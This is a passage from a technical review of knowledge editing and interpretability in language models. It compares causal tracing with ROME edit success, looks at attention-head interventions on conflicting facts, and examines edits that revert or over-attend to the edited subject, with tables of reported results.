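In one example about the Space Needle, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 with noise. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.462, the tracing effect would be (0.462 − 0.001)/(0.923 − 0.001) = 0.5. The experiment then used ROME at the same layer to insert a false answer. The edit's score was the rise in that answer's probability as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

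Facts with a larger tracing effect at a layer were generally no easier to edit there. In GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. Edits in layers 4–9 changed many facts that tracing had located in layers 1–3 or 16–20.

Hase and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in edit success each factor explains. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so tracing a particular fact barely helps predict edit success once the layer is known.

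Those percentages overstate the result a little. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the 94.7% probably comes from how badly editing the last layer works. That leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held where there was more variation, when Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods on five versions of the problem, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. The layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. They got similar results with GPT-2 XL, with another dataset, with scores for reworded prompts and neighbouring subjects, and when they zeroed activations instead of restoring them.

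Tracing did best when the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise added to the subject. That task closely resembles the tracing experiment and has little practical use.

Tracing has two reasonable defences. One is that it helped Meng and colleagues find the right token, since ROME works better at the subject's last token than elsewhere. The other, which Hase and colleagues make, is that tracing correctly describes where information flows, even though an edit may work best somewhere else. Because the residual stream is a running sum, an edit in one layer can override what other layers add. Suppose layers 16–20 together raise the logit of "Seattle" by 3 relative to "Paris". An edit at layer 6 that ends up raising "Paris" by 5 changes the answer, although layer 6 never stored the fact.

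This is a serious problem for choosing heads by attribution patching. Attribution patching estimates the results of activation patching, and causal tracing is a form of activation patching, so even a perfect estimate could rank the wrong places first. A score for the edit itself, such as the steering vector multiplied by the gradient, is less exposed to this problem because it estimates what the edit would do. Hase and colleagues didn't test scores of that kind, and they edited MLP layers in models of at most 6 billion parameters, so their result is a reason for caution about heads but doesn't test them directly.

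### Editing attention instead of the MLP

Meng and colleagues tried editing attention weights in an appendix to the ROME paper. They fine-tuned the query, key and value matrices of all the heads in layer 33 of GPT-2 XL, at the centre of the region where attention had a high causal effect. To limit damage to other facts, they didn't let any weight change by more than 0.001.

They used this edit and ROME to teach the model that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Both edited models gave "Rome" on the prompt used for the edit, but their answers differed on other prompts:

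| Prompt | Attention edit | ROME |
|---|---|---|
| "What is the Eiffel Tower?" | a symbol of France | the symbol of Rome |
| "The Eiffel Tower is right across from" | the Eiffel Tower | St. Peter's Basilica in Rome |

Meng and colleagues take this as evidence that the middle MLP layers recall the fact, while late attention layers use the recalled fact to predict particular words. If so, changing late attention would teach the model to produce a particular phrase without changing the fact it recalls.

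I think that's a plausible reading, but the two edits differ in method as well as location.

Fine-tuning an MLP layer under the same kind of limit also generalises badly. On GPT-2 XL, such an edit succeeded on 48.7% of reworded prompts, compared with 87.9% for fine-tuning without the limit and 96.4% for ROME. Some of the attention edit's failure may therefore come from the limit on the weights. The attention edit also changed every head in the layer, so it doesn't show how well editing a few well-chosen heads would work.

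### Two heads that suppress a word

The case for editing heads is stronger when the model already stores the right answer and another answer competes with it. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-2 small on 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model completes all of these facts correctly without the opening sentence, but repeats the false word 96% of the time when that sentence is included.

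They used direct logit attribution to find the heads that favour the true word over the false one. Two heads, one in layer 10 and one in layer 11, accounted for about 70% of the total contribution in that direction. In both heads, they multiplied the attention weight from the last token to the false word by $\alpha = 5$. If $i$ is the last position and $j$ is the position of the false word, the head output becomes

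$$z_i' = z_i + (\alpha - 1)\,A_{ij}\,v_j .$$

For example, with an attention weight of 0.5, this adds $2v_j$. The vector the edit adds therefore depends on the prompt, even though the heads are fixed.

Changing two heads in GPT-2 raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%. The same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised it from 30% to 50%. Removing the two GPT-2 heads lowered the share from 4.13% to 0.65%, so these heads do affect the answer.

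Attending more to the false word makes the model more truthful because these heads lower the false word's logit rather than recall the true answer, and the edit strengthens that effect. Where the false word isn't in the prompt, they have nothing to suppress, so this edit wouldn't obviously correct a false belief that the model learnt in training. Ortu and colleagues also chose $\alpha$ from four values to maximise the share of true answers, which may make the result look slightly better than it is.

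### Two answers learnt in training

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, study a case closer to the problem of false beliefs, because their models learn both competing answers in training. They wrote biographies of 2,000 invented people and gave 1,000 of them a second biography with a different university or employer. They trained four open models, with 1.2 to 4 billion parameters, on all the biographies. They repeated this with DynamicQA, a dataset of real facts that includes changing and disputed ones.

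They choose heads separately for each example. For each of the two answers, they compute every head's direct contribution to the answer's logit and keep the 30 heads that contribute most. They take the prompts on which the model gives one answer and count how often an intervention switches the model to the other answer. One intervention zeroes the heads that contribute most to the current answer. Another, called JUICE, runs the model once to record the outputs of the heads that support the desired answer, then runs it again with those outputs multiplied by 5.

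Many heads rank in the top 30 for both answers. Pham and colleagues also tried filtering out these shared heads, which left an average of 7 to 14 heads for the invented facts and 5 to 11 for the real ones. Each entry in the table gives the success rate (%) before and after filtering.

| Model | Amplify, invented facts | Amplify, real facts | Zero, invented facts | Zero, real facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
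| GPT-2 XL | 96.0 → 98.3 | 77.7 → 77.7 | 64.6 → 66.9 | 43.4 → 41.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 91.5 → 98.8 | 57.3 → 73.2 | 43.2 → 84.0 | 46.2 → 40.9 |
| OPT-2.7B | 99.4 → 99.8 | 68.4 → 87.1 | 47.6 → 99.4 | 51.6 → 51.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 83.9 → 97.0 | 48.3 → 55.5 | 42.5 → 81.7 | 33.1 → 20.3 |

It makes sense that filtering helps amplification, because only the difference between the two answers' logits matters, as with the city names earlier. A head that adds 2 to both logits adds 10 to both when amplified fivefold, so the difference stays the same. A head that adds 1 to only the desired answer's logit adds 5 when amplified, which shifts the difference by 4 in that answer's favor. Filtering made zeroing work worse on real facts, sometimes slightly and sometimes clearly, perhaps because so few heads remained.

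The high success rates for amplification are less impressive because the method requires the desired answer in advance. It picks the heads that write that answer most strongly and makes them write it five times as strongly. Like a gradient score, it can't be used on a question without a target answer.

Pham and colleagues' results also let us compare fixed heads with query-specific ones. Here the intervention replaces activations with those from a copy of the model trained without the contradictions. The table gives success rates on real facts. The shared heads are those that rank in the top 30 for either answer on at least half of the examples.

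| Model | Best single layer (%) | Shared heads (%) | Number of shared heads | 30 heads per example (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 14.1 | 2.8 | 5 | 47.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 42.5 | 29.3 | 27 | 52.6 |
| OPT-2.7B | 30.3 | 16.1 | 14 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.4 | 14.2 | 24 | 35.4 |

Intervening on heads chosen separately for each example works best on every model. Pham and colleagues conclude that intervening on heads works better than intervening on whole layers, but they compare heads chosen for each example with a single layer used for all examples. Using the same heads for every example works worse than using the best layer. The advantage may therefore come from choosing separately for each example rather than from intervening on heads.

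The comparison is somewhat unfair to fixed heads. The shared set mixes heads that support one answer with heads that support the other, and on GPT-2 XL it contains only five heads, compared with 25 in a layer. A better way to choose a fixed set would be to average each head's contribution to the difference between the model's current answer and the desired one. Still, on Llama-3.2-1B the gap is 23 points with similar numbers of heads (27 and 30), so this is some of the better evidence for query-specific selection. The experiment tests which of two memories the model expresses and doesn't change the weights.

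### Heads that bring back the old answer

Attention heads also matter after a weight edit, because they can undo it. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain prompt but returns to the old one when certain text comes first. For example, an edited model might complete "The President of the United States is" with the new president's name, but give the old name if the prompt begins "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

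On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, all of ROME's edits succeeded on the plain prompts. The old answer came back in 55% of cases after a Wikipedia summary about the old answer, in 62% after repetitions of it, and in 38% after a question like the one about Biden. These rates don't show how often edits fail in general, because the test used only cases where such a prefix had already made at least one of three editing methods fail.

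Xie and colleagues find the responsible heads by converting each head's output at the last token into probabilities over the vocabulary, as if it were the model's final state. They select the heads that give the old answer a probability above 0.1 and set their outputs to zero. The table shows the average probability of each answer, in percent, before and after this change. MEMIT extends ROME by spreading an edit over several layers.

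| Model | Edit | Old answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | ROME | 57.2 → 35.6 | 16.5 → 20.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MEMIT | 56.9 → 37.4 | 15.7 → 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | ROME | 57.8 → 36.5 | 11.8 → 17.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MEMIT | 57.5 → 32.4 | 12.2 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | ROME | 55.7 → 40.0 | 14.0 → 21.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | MEMIT | 55.0 → 37.3 | 13.8 → 22.2 |

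The selected heads clearly contribute to the problem, but removing them only partly solves it. The old answer remains more probable than the new one in every row, and in all but one row (MEMIT on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct), most of the probability the old answer loses goes to words other than the new answer. Backup heads or the MLP layers may account for the old answer's remaining probability.

Removing part of a head's output can be a better tradeoff than removing the whole head. Xie and colleagues split each head's output matrix into directions and removed the 10% that contributed most to the old answer. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct after a ROME edit, this lowered the old answer's probability by 12.8 points and raised the new answer's by 6.5. Removing whole heads lowered the old answer's probability by 21.6 points but raised the new answer's by only 4.2. The starting probabilities differed a little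 between the two experiments, so the comparison is approximate.

Xie and colleagues say these heads carry the original knowledge. But all three kinds of prefix contain or describe the old answer, so the heads may partly be copying it from the prompt, as heads do in Ortu and colleagues' experiments. Testing a prefix that names someone who was never president would help separate the two explanations. If the same heads promoted that name, they would be copying it rather than recalling a fact that survived the edit.

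### Heads that attend too much to the edited subject

A weight edit can also change a model's answers about facts it should leave alone. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, a model may say that the tower's colour is "New York", or that the Pyramids are in New York if the prompt mentions the tower first. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, measured this on GPT-J with 1,683 factual statements. The scores are the percentage of prompts on which the true answer is more probable than the inserted one.

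| Test prompt | Before the edit | After ROME |
|---|---|---|
| a neighbouring subject | 82.4 | 79.5 |
| a neighbouring subject, after a sentence stating the edited fact | 62.0 | 30.4 |
| another property of the edited subject | 79.7 | 11.9 |

The edit does almost no harm on the usual test of specificity (first row), but it does damage when the prompt contains the edited subject.

Wang and colleagues trace much of the damage to attention, even though ROME changes only an MLP matrix. The changed MLP output seems to make later heads attend too much to the edited subject. To test this, they ran the edited model with the original model's attention weights in ten consecutive middle and upper layers. This lowered the probability of the inserted answer by 54% on one type of prompt and by 90% on the other.

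They also looked at whether a few heads were responsible for the wrong answers. They took the head in each layer whose attention to the subject had changed most, and correlated the sum of these changes with the probability of the wrong answer. On prompts about a neighbouring subject, the correlation was 0.55, against 0.43 when they summed the changes in all heads. On prompts about another property, it was 0.53 against 0.50. This is fairly good evidence for singling out a few heads on the first task, but weak evidence on the second.

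Selective Attention Drift Restriction compares the model's attention before and after an edit to find the heads that drift most, then adds a penalty to the editing objective that keeps these heads close to their original behaviour. The selection uses no gradient. Finding these heads helps to contain the edit, but the new fact is stored elsewhere.

Across five editing methods and five models with 1.1 to 20 billion parameters, the penalty improved scores on the two harder tests by up to 131% and 296%, while edit success fell by as little as 0.19%. These are the largest improvements observed, and they are relative to low starting scores. For example, a 296% improvement on a score of 11.9% would give about 47%, still far below the unedited model's 79.7%.

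### One location for every fact, or a new one each time?

Weight editing involves a similar choice between fixed and query-specific selection. Research on that choice concerns layers and neurons, not attention heads, so it can't determine which heads to edit.

Hase and colleagues' results favour editing a fixed layer. In their ROME experiment, a layer's average success explained nearly all the variation in edit success, leaving at most 5.3% for anything specific to a fact. Tracing each fact to choose its own layer would therefore have gained almost nothing. ROME's success on the original prompt was near-perfect, but other ways of choosing a layer might do better on harder measures. *Golden Layers* (2026) tests more directly whether one fixed layer can nearly match the best layer for each example. SaLEM, a method from 2024, is closer to gradient saliency for heads, since it uses saliency to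 choose which layers to edit.

The Query Localization hypothesis, presented at ICLR 2025, ties neurons to queries rather than to facts. If it is right, two wordings of a question about the same fact can depend on different neurons, so an edit based on one wording may miss the neurons that matter for the other. This resembles the finding that circuits vary with a prompt's template.

Meng and colleagues' comparison of editing methods also includes Knowledge Neurons, which uses gradient-based attribution to find the neurons behind a fact, then changes the corresponding rows of the MLP matrices. On GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 22.2% of cases before any edit, 28.7% after editing with Knowledge Neurons and 100% after editing with ROME. On reworded prompts, Knowledge Neurons reached 28.0%. Its poor results could come from the way it changes the weights, since ROME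 computes its update quite differently and succeeds when applied at many different layers. Isolating the effect of the gradient would require applying the same update to neurons chosen in other ways.
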